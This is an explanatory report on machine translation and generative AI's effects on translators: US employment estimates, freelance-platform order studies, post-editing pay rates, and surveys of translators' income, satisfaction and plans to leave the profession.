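Interpreters' and translators' pay has slipped relative to that of other workers. Slator put their median wage in 2018 at $49,930, 29% above the national median of $38,640, and that lead has since shrunk to 18%. Their mean wage was $58,140 in May 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with a national mean of $53,490 a year earlier, but it dropped below the national mean within the following five years. WageDex calculates that their median wage rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for a typical occupation.

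Single years in this series are unreliable. Median pay fell by 6% in 2021 and rose by 9% in 2022, probably more because of who was in the survey than because of changes in pay. A decline over several years is more convincing, and it fits Burn-Murdoch's view that machine translation lowers the perceived value of the work. But the figures exclude the self-employed, so the halved rates that translators described to Sarah O'Connor cannot have caused the decline. If staff pay has slipped while the agencies' cuts fell mainly on freelancers, the average loss across the whole occupation is probably larger than the official figures suggest.

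### How the Google Translate study works

Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimated how many translator jobs never appeared by comparing places with higher and lower use of translation software. If the software displaces translators, their employment should have done worse where use was higher, even if it grew nearly everywhere.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey divided the United States into 695 local labour markets and studied the years after 2010, when Google released its translation app. Nobody directly records how much each area uses machine translation, so they used local interest in Google Translate as a stand-in. Their counts of translators and interpreters came from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), an app's summary of a lecture on the research. A household survey is useful here because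 it reaches the self-employed.

Comparing areas removes the influences they all share, such as a national recession or pandemic, but differences between the areas can still distort the results. A city with many recent immigrants may have more people looking up Google Translate and also more work for interpreters, which would hide some of any damage to translators. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people may turn to the free app in places where translators are leaving and there is no one to hire.

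The researchers used two standard techniques to address such problems. The first is an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much an area uses machine translation but has no other connection to translator employment there. The estimate uses only the differences in use that this factor explains, so local circumstances that raise both searches and jobs do not distort the result. The method works only if the factor has no other connection to employment, which statistics cannot fully prove.

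The second technique is the placebo regression. It repeats the calculation where machine translation should make no difference, for example on an unrelated occupation or on years before the technology existed. An "effect" that also appears there must come from something else, such as a local economy in decline. Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that both the instrumental variable and a series of placebo tests support their finding that more use of Google Translate goes with fewer translator jobs.

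### The size of the effect

Summaries of the study give the effect in two different units. Coconote reports 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1% increase in the use of machine translation. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports a 0.71% drop in job growth. If jobs would otherwise have grown by 3%, the first version leaves growth of 2.3%, while the second leaves it almost unchanged at 2.98%. Percentage points fit the study's other main result, a national shortfall of about 28,000 jobs, much better. The 1% increase is in an area's interest in Google Translate, which is different from one more person in a hundred using it, and it can't be converted into a number of texts.

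Frey describes the 28,000 as jobs that would have been expected to appear between 2010 and 2023 if machine translation had not spread. The bureau counted 78,300 jobs in 2023, so on this estimate there would otherwise have been about 106,000, over a third more. The shortfall averages a little over 2,000 jobs a year.

The study also covers people who use languages at work without being translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey analysed millions of job advertisements to see how often employers asked for a foreign language. Demand for all five languages they examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German) grew less where people used machine translation more. Frey reports that the decline was smaller in IT and engineering. Employers hire bilingual receptionists, sales staff and nurses partly to deal with short messages and simple questions, which free apps handle best. The advertisements and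 the employment figures come from different sources, so their agreement makes it less likely that an error in one of them produced the result.

### What the study can and cannot support

The 28,000 jobs are ones that would otherwise have been added, not layoffs. The researchers' VoxEU column describes a decline in translator employment, which readers can easily take to mean that people lost their jobs. Nationally, the number of interpreters and translators on staff rose from 47,950 in 2011 to 51,560 in 2023, and the total including the self-employed also rose. The slower growth probably did the most harm to people who would have entered the profession but never did, and no survey of translators includes them.

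The searches have drawn the most direct criticism. wxrks, a company that sells translation software, quotes a man it calls Gabriel, who says that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while the companies that buy most translation go through suppliers and purchasing departments. He adds that agencies do not advertise translation jobs.

He is right that the searches are a crude measure of what businesses do. But they only need to be higher in places where businesses also use more machine translation, and a business whose employees all have the app on their phones is more likely to try it at work. If the measure is merely imprecise, the estimated effect usually comes out too small. The objection would be serious if searches tracked something else that harms translators, which the instrument and the placebo tests are meant to detect. His point about advertisements does not affect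 the main finding, because the employment figures come from a household survey and the researchers used advertisements to study language skills in other jobs.

Adding up local differences into a national total is less reliable, because it assumes that machine translation in one area does not affect translators in another, which is doubtful for online work. If a company in New York replaces a translator in Ohio with Google Translate, the job loss appears in Ohio but the Google Translate use appears in New York, so the comparison misses the loss. If an agency in a city with many Google Translate users loses orders to an agency elsewhere, the comparison counts a loss even though the work has only moved. These errors go in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so the 28,000 figure is better read as a rough estimate in the tens of thousands.

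Most areas also have few translator jobs. Dividing 78,300 jobs among 695 markets gives an average of 113, and most markets must have far fewer because translators cluster in big cities. A sample survey will find only a few translators in these smaller markets, which makes the estimate less precise but should not bias it.

The study's biggest limitation for today's debate is the period it covers. Google Translate used statistical methods for the first six of the thirteen years and neural networks for most of the rest, while ChatGPT was available for only about the last year. The study is good evidence that free, mediocre machine translation slowed the growth of a profession, but it does not separately measure damage from LLMs. Staff numbers since 2022 do not show such damage either, though the falling number of self-employed translators may. The Financial Times reports that new translation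 projects advertised on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, which official statistics on employees would not capture.

### Other countries

Official data series as long as the American ones are harder to find for other countries. The ten-country vacancy data that Borgonovi and colleagues used stop in 2019. The Chinese total that Peng Tianyang gave in 樊's article is about 93 times the American one, though China's population is only about four times as large. China must be counting a much wider range of people, possibly including many who translate only occasionally as part of another job. A total that broad could keep growing while full-time translators lost work.

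## Freelance translation orders after neural translation and ChatGPT

On online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients post jobs, freelancers bid for them, and the site records each hire and payment. These records can show a drop in translation orders that statistics on employees miss. Economists have used them to study translators' orders after Google moved to neural machine translation in 2016 and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Orders fell both times, but the size of the declines is less clear, and the most quoted percentages are easy to misread.

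### Why the effect appears on freelance sites first

In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who studied Upwork, explain that an employee's job combines many tasks, such as answering emails, going to meetings and dealing with clients. Software that takes over one of them rarely removes the job, so early effects may not show up in employment statistics. A freelance order is often a single task with a deadline, which a client can give to a chatbot instead. According to the Online Labour Observatory's *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?*, employers on freelance sites can also change their hiring almost at once because of the lack of regulation.

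The short contracts that make freelance sites quick to reflect changes in demand also make them unrepresentative. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the sites cover a small part of the labour market and consist mostly of short individual contracts. A translator who has worked for the same agency for ten years may never have used one of these sites.

### Comparing translation with translation

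Orders can fall for many reasons, so most of these studies use a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose translators average 10 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 8 after it, while freelancers whose work AI cannot do go from 10 to 9. Because the other group lost one job a month for reasons other than AI, the method attributes only one of the translators' two lost jobs to ChatGPT. This is valid if the two groups' orders would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Researchers can check whether they did before the release, but have to assume they would have continued to.

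Google moved different languages to neural translation at different times, which made an unusually good comparison possible. Translators working between languages still on the old system could serve as a comparison group for those whose languages had switched, since a general slump in translation would have hit both.

According to Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' summary of work by Yilmaz and co-authors, transactions for regular translation fell by 13–20%, while those for transcreation, the freer rewriting used in advertising, did not change. Translators' earnings fell because they received fewer orders; their prices did not change significantly. American employers were still adding interpreters and translators in those years.

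The researchers have since applied the method to ChatGPT, using transactions from 2022 and 2023 on the same marketplace. According to *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, ChatGPT reduced demand by much more than Google's system had. Demand also fell for transcreation, which includes advertising work and had not declined after Google's system was introduced about five years earlier.

The newer result is the better guide because it uses actual paid orders. An earlier version, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, suggested that ChatGPT spared creative and cultural work much as Google's system did, but its ChatGPT evidence came from questions and answers on the Stack Exchange forums.

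### Comparing translators with construction designers

ChatGPT launched in all languages on the same day, so most researchers have compared translators with another occupation. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026) compares them with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could barely affect at the time. Its data come from one large freelance platform that serves more than 180 countries.

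Qiao and colleagues collected the work histories of 7,181 translators and 6,293 construction designers and dropped anyone who had never taken a job before November 2022. The remaining translators had taken more jobs at lower prices than the designers, so the researchers paired translators with similar designers, judged by past jobs, experience, price per job, hourly rate and client ratings, and dropped workers without a close match. That left 2,276 workers, about half of them translators. The comparison covers May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. It omits November and December 2022 because of the holidays and because some people may have anticipated ChatGPT's release.

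After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs translators took fell by 9.0% relative to designers, and their earnings fell by 29.7%. The two groups had moved together before then. The gap was already there in January 2023 and grew, especially after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. When the effects of the two releases are estimated separately, ChatGPT accounts for most of the fall and GPT-4 for a small further decline. The number of jobs web developers took on the same platform rose by 6.4% relative to designers, and their earnings rose by 66.5%.

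Other versions of the calculation give smaller losses. When Qiao and colleagues allowed each market its own trend over time, the estimated losses were 6.2% of translators' jobs and 24.2% of their earnings. When they compared translators with a weighted mix of designers instead of using matched pairs, the losses were 5.4% and 15.5%.

Construction designers may be a poor comparison group. Qiao and colleagues compared eleven more markets with them, and ten of the thirteen markets in total did better than the designers. Photographers' earnings rose by 177% on this measure, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT. One possible explanation is that construction design had a poor 2023 for reasons specific to that market, which would make every other group look better by comparison. In that case, translators' real loss would be larger than the estimate.

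### What "9.0%" means when most months are empty

Another explanation for the photographers lies in the arithmetic. Qiao and colleagues worked with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Their estimate for translators' jobs is −0.094, which should mean that, after allowing for the designers:

log(jobs after) − log(jobs before) = −0.094

Undoing the logarithm gives the ratio of after to before, e^−0.094, or about 0.910, which is a fall of 9.0%. By the same calculation, the earnings estimate of −0.353 is a fall of 29.7%.

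But zero has no logarithm, and most freelancers on the platform have no job in most months. Before the matching, translators had a translation job in only 17,449 of 91,744 worker-months, or 19%. The final data still include months without jobs, since the 36,416 observations in the results equal 2,276 workers times 16 months. Qiao and colleagues do not explain how they handled these months. The usual solution is to use log(1 + jobs), so a month without jobs counts as zero.

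Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that the results of this trick are not percentages. Going from no job to one job has no percentage size, because any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms. The formula still gives it a size, which depends on the units used. Chen and Roth recalculated estimates from published economics papers that used a similar transformation. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than its original size.

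If Qiao and colleagues added one to each job count before taking logs, the 9.0% probably understates the loss of jobs. Suppose a translator has one job in each of four months out of ten and none in the other six. The average of log(1 + jobs) is then 0.4 × 0.693, or 0.277. It falls by 0.094 if the translator has a job in only about 2.6 months out of ten, which is a third fewer jobs. For someone with 20 jobs every month, the same drop means a loss of about 9%, but few people on the platform are that busy. The average translator there took 0.43 translation jobs a month and earned about $112 from them.

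Another of their measures, which doesn't use a logarithm, is translation's share of all the jobs a worker takes in a month, counted as zero in months with no jobs. It fell by 5.7 percentage points. The average share for all translators before matching was 16.9%, so if the matched translators were similar, the share fell by about a third. That is closer to the worked example than to 9%.

The earnings figure is even less reliable as a percentage. When a month's only job, worth $300, disappears, log(1 + jobs) drops by 0.69 but log(1 + earnings) drops by 5.7. Losing jobs at unchanged prices is enough to make the earnings estimate much larger than the jobs estimate, so the gap between 9.0% and 29.7% is not evidence that translators were paid less per job. The earnings estimate also depends on the currency unit. If an extra 5% of months had no work after ChatGPT, then by Chen and Roth's approximation,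 measuring the same earnings in cents instead of dollars would give −0.353 − 0.05 × log(100), or about −0.58, a loss of 44%.

This casts little doubt on whether translators lost work, since the measure without a logarithm fell too. The researchers could get a real percentage by comparing average numbers of jobs directly, for example with the Poisson regression that Chen and Roth recommend.

### Did experienced translators leave?

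Qiao and colleagues also split translators at the median number of past jobs. By their calculation, the less experienced half lost 4.3% of their jobs and the more experienced half lost 13.6%. They write that experienced translators seem more likely to leave the market, but they measured jobs taken, not departures. Experienced translators may have expected demand to fall and left, or they may have stayed and won fewer bids because ChatGPT removed the advantage of their experience.

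There is a duller possibility too. Someone who rarely has a job cannot lose many, so beginners were bound to show a small fall.

Data from Upwork offer some support for the finding. Hui, Reshef and Zhou report that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in text-heavy work such as copyediting and proofreading had about 2% fewer new contracts per month and earned about 5% less. Those with better client feedback and stronger records lost more than others in the same occupation. The Brookings article attributes this to AI letting weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, which gives clients less reason to pay extra for a reputation.

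### The inflection-point model

The same chatbot hurt translators and helped web developers, and Qiao and colleagues built a model to explain this. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. As *a* rises, freelancers save time, and the cost of doing a job drops from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. But some clients also stop hiring and use AI themselves, which lowers the market's potential, *S*(*a*). The price of a job is *S*(*a*) minus *b* times the total number of jobs that all freelancers supply. There are *n* identical freelancers, and each chooses how many jobs to take given what the others do, which economists call Cournot competition. The result is:

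jobs per freelancer = (*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*) ÷ (*b*(*n* + 1))

An improvement in AI raises the numerator of this fraction by cutting costs and lowers it by driving away clients. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, as word spreads and developers build specialised software. At some value of *a*, the inflection point, the losses overtake the savings, and every further improvement reduces freelancers' jobs and profits.

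In an invented example where *S*(*a*) = 100 − 40*a*², *c* = 40, *b* = 1 and there are nine freelancers, the inflection point is at 50%.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Price per job | Cost per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 40 | 6 | 36 |
| 50% | 27 | 20 | 7 | 49 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

The price falls throughout, even while freelancers are better off, so translators could not tell from lower prices alone which side of the point they are on.

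According to the model, AI had passed the inflection point for translation, but not for web development, by the time ChatGPT appeared. The Google results fit the model reasonably well, since regular translation lost orders in 2016 and 2017, while transcreation lost them only after 2022.

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea by estimating the effects of ChatGPT's first release and of GPT-4 in all thirteen markets. Under the model, a market can gain twice, lose twice, or gain and then lose, but it cannot lose and then gain. None did. However, only the three markets that lost from the first release (translation, business writing, and language tutoring with interpreting) could have contradicted the model.

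The model's pessimistic long-run prediction is also more an assumption than a finding. Cheaper translation brings in more orders at first, as in the table, but Qiao and colleagues assume that clients eventually leave faster than costs fall. They also keep the number of freelancers fixed, which fits poorly with the idea that experienced translators are leaving. They acknowledge that the model cannot predict where an occupation's inflection point lies.

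### Counting job postings

Studies that follow workers already on a platform miss newcomers. Qiao and colleagues could not collect all the translation postings because there were more than the site's search limits allowed. Other researchers have counted the postings.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) used more than three million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 on a leading platform that asked to remain anonymous. Software grouped the postings into 116 clusters by the skills employers listed. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label each cluster as work that an LLM could replace, complement or leave unaffected, and overruled the labels they disagreed with. This gave 12 replaceable clusters, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected.

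Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation was 20–50% lower than expected without ChatGPT. It was 23% lower for translation between Western European languages and 25% lower for all replaceable skills combined. The decline was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Longer projects may include more work that chatbots handle badly, or clients may have been slower to change them.

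Postings in the replaceable clusters fell by 7%. For that to be 25% below the counterfactual, the counterfactual must have grown by about 24% (0.93 ÷ 0.75 = 1.24). Most of the estimated loss is therefore growth that other freelancers saw and translators and writers did not, much like the missing jobs in the Google Translate study of American cities. It still counts as lost work if the unaffected clusters are a good guide to what would otherwise have happened, but it counts for less if clients were moving their budgets to other kinds of project anyway.

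The Financial Times cites a fall of almost 50% in new translation projects, the largest figure in circulation. The figure comes from the Online Labour Index, which Oxford researchers built by automatically collecting new postings from several platforms. The Online Labour Observatory, which runs the index, puts writing and translation combined only about 10% below their average before ChatGPT.

Both numbers can be right. A steady decline from 100 to 50 averages 75, so comparing averages shows a smaller drop than comparing the start with the end. The earlier average may also include years with fewer postings, and writing may have fallen by less than translation. Neither figure has a comparison group, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI.

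The Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* reports that changes to the researchers' software and to the websites sometimes made the counts jump. It describes the demand figures as reasonably comparable from 2021 onwards. The researchers lost access to the data in September 2024, so the newspaper's two-year period can cover at most 22 months.

In another simple count, reported by Entrepreneur, Henley Wing Chiu of the hiring-data site Bloomberry found that translation postings on Upwork fell by 19% between November 2022 and February 2024, while most of the twelve categories he tracked grew. That decline is closer to Teutloff and colleagues' estimate than to the index.

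### How far the platform studies can be trusted

Most of the studies cover only one platform each. Several researchers do not name theirs, and some may have used the same one, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Online Labour Index covers several sites and also shows a fall, which partly offsets this weakness.

The studies disagree about software work but all find losses in language work, which makes the result for translators more convincing. Researchers at Imperial College London found that weekly demand for freelancers in automation-prone occupations fell 21% within seven months of ChatGPT's release. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, that study found a 21% fall in software and web development. Qiao and colleagues found gains for web developers in the same market, and the Observatory found no clear change in software work. These differences may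 arise because the studies used different comparison groups, and some counted postings while others followed existing workers.

Work could also have moved off the platforms. A client who finds a good translator on Upwork can pay that person directly next time, so the site records one fewer order even though the translator still has the work. This would distort a difference-in-differences estimate only if translators' clients began leaving faster than designers' clients just when ChatGPT came out. It is a more serious problem for the simple order counts.

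*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) covers the buyers' side, using payment records from Ramp, an American company that manages business expenses. It follows firms that were paying freelance marketplaces in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on marketplaces most, each dollar drop in marketplace spending was accompanied by only three cents more spending on AI. Among the next most reliant group, the increase was 30 cents.

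These figures are less dramatic than they look. Stevens chose firms because they were hiring freelancers at the time, and some would have stopped anyway once their projects ended. Total spending on marketplaces began to fall only around the third quarter of 2024, so the shrinking share before then mostly reflects growth in the firms' other spending. He also warns that the firms most dependent on freelancers were already cutting back before ChatGPT. The records do not separate translation from logo design or programming, or show whether a firm that left a marketplace kept paying the same freelancer directly.

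The most important limitation now is probably that these studies cover short periods. The data in Qiao and colleagues and in Teutloff and colleagues end in autumn 2023, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou had six to eight months of data. The studies measured how clients responded to the first versions of ChatGPT, which translated much less well than current models. Losses were still growing when the data ended, on Upwork and on the platform that Qiao and colleagues used. No comparably careful estimate exists for translation orders in 2025 or 2026.

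### "Writing" on these sites is not technical writing

Several of the studies report losses for writers, but these may not apply to technical writers because the studies mostly covered other kinds of work. Qiao and colleagues' business writers lost 7.6% of their jobs, slightly less than translators. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, the hardest-hit writing was real-estate copy, down 52%, and "About us" pages for company websites, down 59%. Hui, Reshef and Zhou looked at copyeditors and proofreaders, and the Imperial researchers started from ghostwriters who wrote essays for American students.

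Later data are no more specific to translation. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with changes in Upwork postings between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Postings for content writing (blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions) fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Of the 63 kinds of work compared, 43 followed the expected pattern, gaining share if ChatGPT users rarely asked for them and losing it if they often did. The other 20 did not, so heavy use of ChatGPT for a task only roughly predicts whether freelancers lose that work.

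The platform studies provide very little evidence for or against the displacement of technical writers. People who write manuals are usually salaried, and their work takes interviews and testing, unlike a product page, which a client can describe in a paragraph and judge by reading.

### Freelancers in low-income countries

Many workers on freelance sites live in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Eastern Europe. Qiao and colleagues found no significant difference by location in how translators fared after ChatGPT, although web developers in the United States gained more than those elsewhere. They explain that translators lost work because clients stopped ordering, regardless of where the translators lived or how well they used AI.

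Two November 2026 interview studies of freelancers describe how clients negotiate, though neither covers translators. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in design, software, marketing and writing. Twenty-one used generative AI, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. One woman in online marketing said that clients who offered her less would explain, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can use this argument to lower an offer even when it is wrong. It could work particularly well against translators, whose clients often cannot judge the quality of a translation.

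In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers in Kenya who did writing, transcription, web work and virtual assistance, and they described growing competition. Competition has probably grown for translators too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review a study of writing and translation jobs in which demand fell faster than the number of active freelancers, leaving more people bidding for each job.

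Only three of Hasan's thirty interviewees directly described pressure on prices, so his account shows how rates could fall but not how often they do. The platform studies do not settle that question either. Google's neural system had little effect on translators' prices in 2016 and 2017, and the estimate of ChatGPT's effect on earnings cannot separate lower prices from fewer jobs.

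## Post-editing: what translators are paid to correct machine output

The freelance platforms' records cannot distinguish lower prices from fewer jobs, but price changes are easier to see in post-editing. An agency that moves from translation to post-editing usually sets a new, lower rate, and translators can report both the old and new rates. Whether they end up poorer depends on how much faster they work and whether they get enough work to fill the day.

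### How agencies set the price

In a typical job, the agency runs the client's text through a machine translation system and sends the translator a file with a draft of every sentence. The agency usually dictates the rate, and translators may not find out how good the drafts are until they start work.

Agencies can pay by the word, by the hour or by the amount of correction. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, found that Belgian agencies paid for post-editing by the word in 63 of 79 cases. Among freelancers who gave a preference, 59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland preferred to charge by the hour. When a bad machine draft takes longer to correct, an hourly rate makes the agency pay for the extra time, which a word rate leaves unpaid. But somebody has to estimate the hours in advance, and the agency may estimate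 too few.

Edit-distance pricing pays translators by the number of changes between the machine's version and the corrected one. A translator who rewrites half the text earns more than one who changes a few words, but spending five minutes checking a legal term and rightly leaving it alone adds nothing to the count. Girletti and Lefer cite a focus group in which representatives of eight British language companies considered hourly and edit-distance pricing the least useful methods, though they recognised that word rates also have drawbacks for freelancers.

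In 81% of post-editing cases, Belgian agencies also paid less for sentences that resembled ones in the translation memory. According to Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), a fuller report on the Belgian answers, some agencies expect translators to check certain segments without pay.

### How far the rate falls

Girletti and Lefer collected 176 valid responses in Belgium between June and August 2024, and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. They recruited respondents through the national translators' associations and their own social media. Belgian agencies paid a mean of €0.10 a word for translation, €0.06 for post-editing (40% less), and €0.03 for revising another person's translation.

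The 40% is the gap between 90 answers about translation rates and 40 about post-editing rates, not a cut that every translator has taken. It would exaggerate the effect if translators who accept post-editing already charged less for translation. Differences between languages do not seem to explain the gap, since it also appears within single language pairs. The mean rate from Dutch into French was €0.10 for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, and from English into French it was €0.09 and €0.05.

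Two translators have described steeper cuts. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. At the new rate, a 40-minute episode would pay $60 instead of $200. A translator who works between Spanish, English and Estonian said that agencies in her field had cut their word rates by about half. Their experiences may not be typical.

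Post-editing can also pay reasonably well. Swiss freelancers charged direct clients about CHF 94 an hour for it, slightly more than the CHF 90 they charged for revision. Among respondents who gave details of their post-editing, 60% of the Swiss worked for direct clients, compared with 16% of the Belgians. Many respondents in both groups described agency rates as non-negotiable, so low post-editing rates may have as much to do with bargaining power as with machine translation.

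Belgian agencies still pay about €0.10 a word for translation, the same rate as in a 2018 market survey, though inflation has reduced what that buys. Translators' average pay per word can still fall as work shifts to post-editing, which pays less. Belgian translators who offered post-editing said it made up 27% of their workload on average. If that means 27% of their words, they earn about €0.089 a word overall, 11% less than for translation alone, even if no agency has cut either rate.

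### What a day's work pays

Suppose a translator does 2,500 words a day at $0.12 a word and earns $300. At half the rate, earning $300 takes 5,000 words a day, so the translator has to work twice as fast. If post-editing is only 1.5 times as fast, the translator gets through 3,750 words and earns $225. In general:

new daily pay ÷ old daily pay = speed gain × (post-editing rate ÷ translation rate)

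With the Belgian pay gap of 40%, a translator has to work 1.67 times as fast when post-editing to earn as much per hour as when translating. Čermoch would have to work 3.3 times as fast.

The measured gains in speed vary a great deal with the text and the languages. In 2019 Samuel Läubli and colleagues had professional translators work on financial texts using a translation memory, with and without neural machine translation. The machine drafts made them about 60% faster from German into French, but only about 9% faster from German into Italian. The finished texts were as good as those produced without the drafts, or slightly better. In a 2018 study by Antonio Toral and colleagues, six professional translators with literary experience translated a chapter of a fantasy novel into Catalan 36% faster when they corrected neural output than when they worked from scratch.

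| Text | Speed gain | Daily pay at half the rate | Daily pay at 40% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 1.5 | $225 | $270 |
| Finance, German to French | 1.6 | $240 | $288 |
| Finance, German to Italian | 1.09 | $164 | $196 |
| Novel, English to Catalan | 1.36 | $204 | $245 |

None of these gains restores the original $300. Both experiments used systems from before ChatGPT. Current models probably leave less to correct in ordinary texts, so the gain may be larger today, but an agency that notices its post-editors speeding up can also lower the rate again.

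The daily earnings in the table depend on the translator having enough work to fill the day. To earn $288, the translator has to receive 4,000 words a day instead of 2,500. If the agency still sends 2,500, the translator earns $180 for a little under two-thirds of a day's work and nothing for the rest of the day. That matters for translators who are already short of orders.

Hourly rates give a rough idea of how fast agencies need post-editors paid by the word to work. Seven Belgian freelancers reported that agencies paid them a mean of €33 an hour for post-editing. At €0.06 a word, a post-editor has to correct about 550 words an hour to earn that, or 4,400 in an eight-hour day.

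### Effort and satisfaction

Post-editing can be faster than translation and still be more tiring. In the Catalan experiment, translators who corrected neural output typed 23% less and paused 42% less often, but their pauses were 25% longer because they had more to think about at each one. So Mark Rawson's complaint that post-editing is two or three times harder than translation does not mean that it takes two or three times as long.

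Post-editing can also take longer than agencies allow for when they base their estimates on revision. Girletti and Lefer cite Girletti's earlier research, in which post-editing took more time than revising a person's translation. One of O'Connor's interviewees found it exhausting to rush to protect an hourly income while trying to let no errors through. Čermoch, who had enjoyed the creative side of subtitling, called what was left "boring and bland and lifeless".

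The best evidence on satisfaction comes from a survey of 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) in August and September 2024. Members who did more post-editing were less satisfied with their work, felt less in control of it, were less likely to think their pay fair and reported poorer wellbeing (Sakamoto 2026, *Translator Work-Related Quality of Life report published*). But they enjoyed post-editing more than members who did little of it, perhaps because people who dislike the work avoid it.

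These are correlations, and the cause could run in either direction. Post-editing may make translators unhappy, or translators who lack good clients may already be unhappy and take post-editing because they can't find better work. The members' general satisfaction was moderately high, and they scored better than British academics on most aspects of working life. ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) adds that only a quarter felt their pay was fair for their experience.

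Of the 52 freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's Belgian survey who post-edited for agencies, 21% were satisfied with the income from it, the lowest figure in the survey. Satisfaction with income from translating for agencies was also low, at 33%, compared with 67% for translating for direct clients. Across both countries, people complained much more about the level of the rates than about how they were calculated.

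### Refusing the work and leaving the trade

About half of the Belgian freelancers did not offer post-editing. Some had enough translation work, or no client had asked. Others found it dull, thought it badly paid or believed that it harmed the profession. The French translators' society SFT found in 2022 that 57% of respondents refused post-editing because it was uninteresting or paid too little, as Bowker and Rodrigues report. Respondents who accepted it got about 20% of their business from it. Some translators reject AI altogether. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), from Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, quotes one who said that "responsible use of AI in translation means do not use it".

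O'Connor heard that less experienced people were replacing translators who refuse post-editing work, and Sakamoto's data partly support this. The ITI members willing to post-edit tended to have less than ten years' experience and a lower grade of membership, but they also tended to have a degree in translation studies.

Surveys of translators' plans suggest that a substantial minority may leave:

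| Place | Who answered | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| France | SFT survey, June–July 2022 | 9% were considering a career change, and another 15% planned to make translation a smaller part of their work |
| United Kingdom | 381 ITI members, August–September 2024 | 66% intended to stay for at least five years |
| Europe | 654 freelancers in 42 countries, 2025 edition of an annual survey | 23% were considering leaving |
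| Quebec | 197 members of the professional association, November–December 2025 | 29% were thinking of leaving because of AI, and 18% were undecided |

The surveys in the table asked different people different questions, and only the Quebec question was specifically about AI, so the figures are not evidence of a steady rise. People who think about leaving may also stay for years.

Post-editing itself may not be driving people out of the profession. In Sakamoto's analysis, members' attitudes to post-editing did not predict whether they meant to stay. Thirty wrote that they were considering leaving, most often because of too little work or low rates, and many blamed AI for the shortage of work. Another 78 mentioned having too little work but were not planning to change career.

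Departures and doubts among experienced translators also affect beginners, who learn from them. Bowker and Rodrigues asked respondents whether AI had changed their willingness to supervise student placements. Of the 48 in a position to supervise, 27% were no longer willing, 21% were less willing and 15% were more willing.

### What translators report about income and lost work

The most quoted figures on lost work come from the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports that in April 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% had lost income without losing work, which would fit a fall in rates. The figures cover at most the first seventeen months after ChatGPT's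 release.

Girletti and Lefer report that the 2024 edition of the annual European Language Industry Survey, which covered 919 freelancers in 49 countries, was the first to record an overall decline in their workload and prices. In 2025 only 57% said they earned enough from freelancing, and fewer than half considered translation a viable long-term career. Among those with less than two years' experience, the share who saw it as viable fell from 69% to 41% in a year.

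CIOL quotes the 2026 edition as describing a gradual shift from "pure production" to a wider range of language services, amid widespread concerns. Its panellists suggested that freelancers learn to use AI, specialise, offer other services and look for direct clients. The Belgian and Swiss figures support looking for direct clients, who pay more. But many respondents to the 2025 edition wanted more direct clients and mostly failed to find them.

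In 2024 the European Language Council surveyed about 600 people, 83% of them freelancers. Around 70% said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5% reported less work. In the same year, however, ELIS found that most freelance translators reported price drops. Differences between the samples may explain the gap. A translator could also truthfully report an unchanged translation rate while doing more post-editing at a lower rate, as the Belgian figures suggest.

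In Quebec, where the association's members work mostly from English into French, respondents commonly reported that they had lost work or clients to AI tools, though some were unsure. More agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of the 307 who answered a question about their opinion of AI, 44% had mixed feelings, more than a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative.

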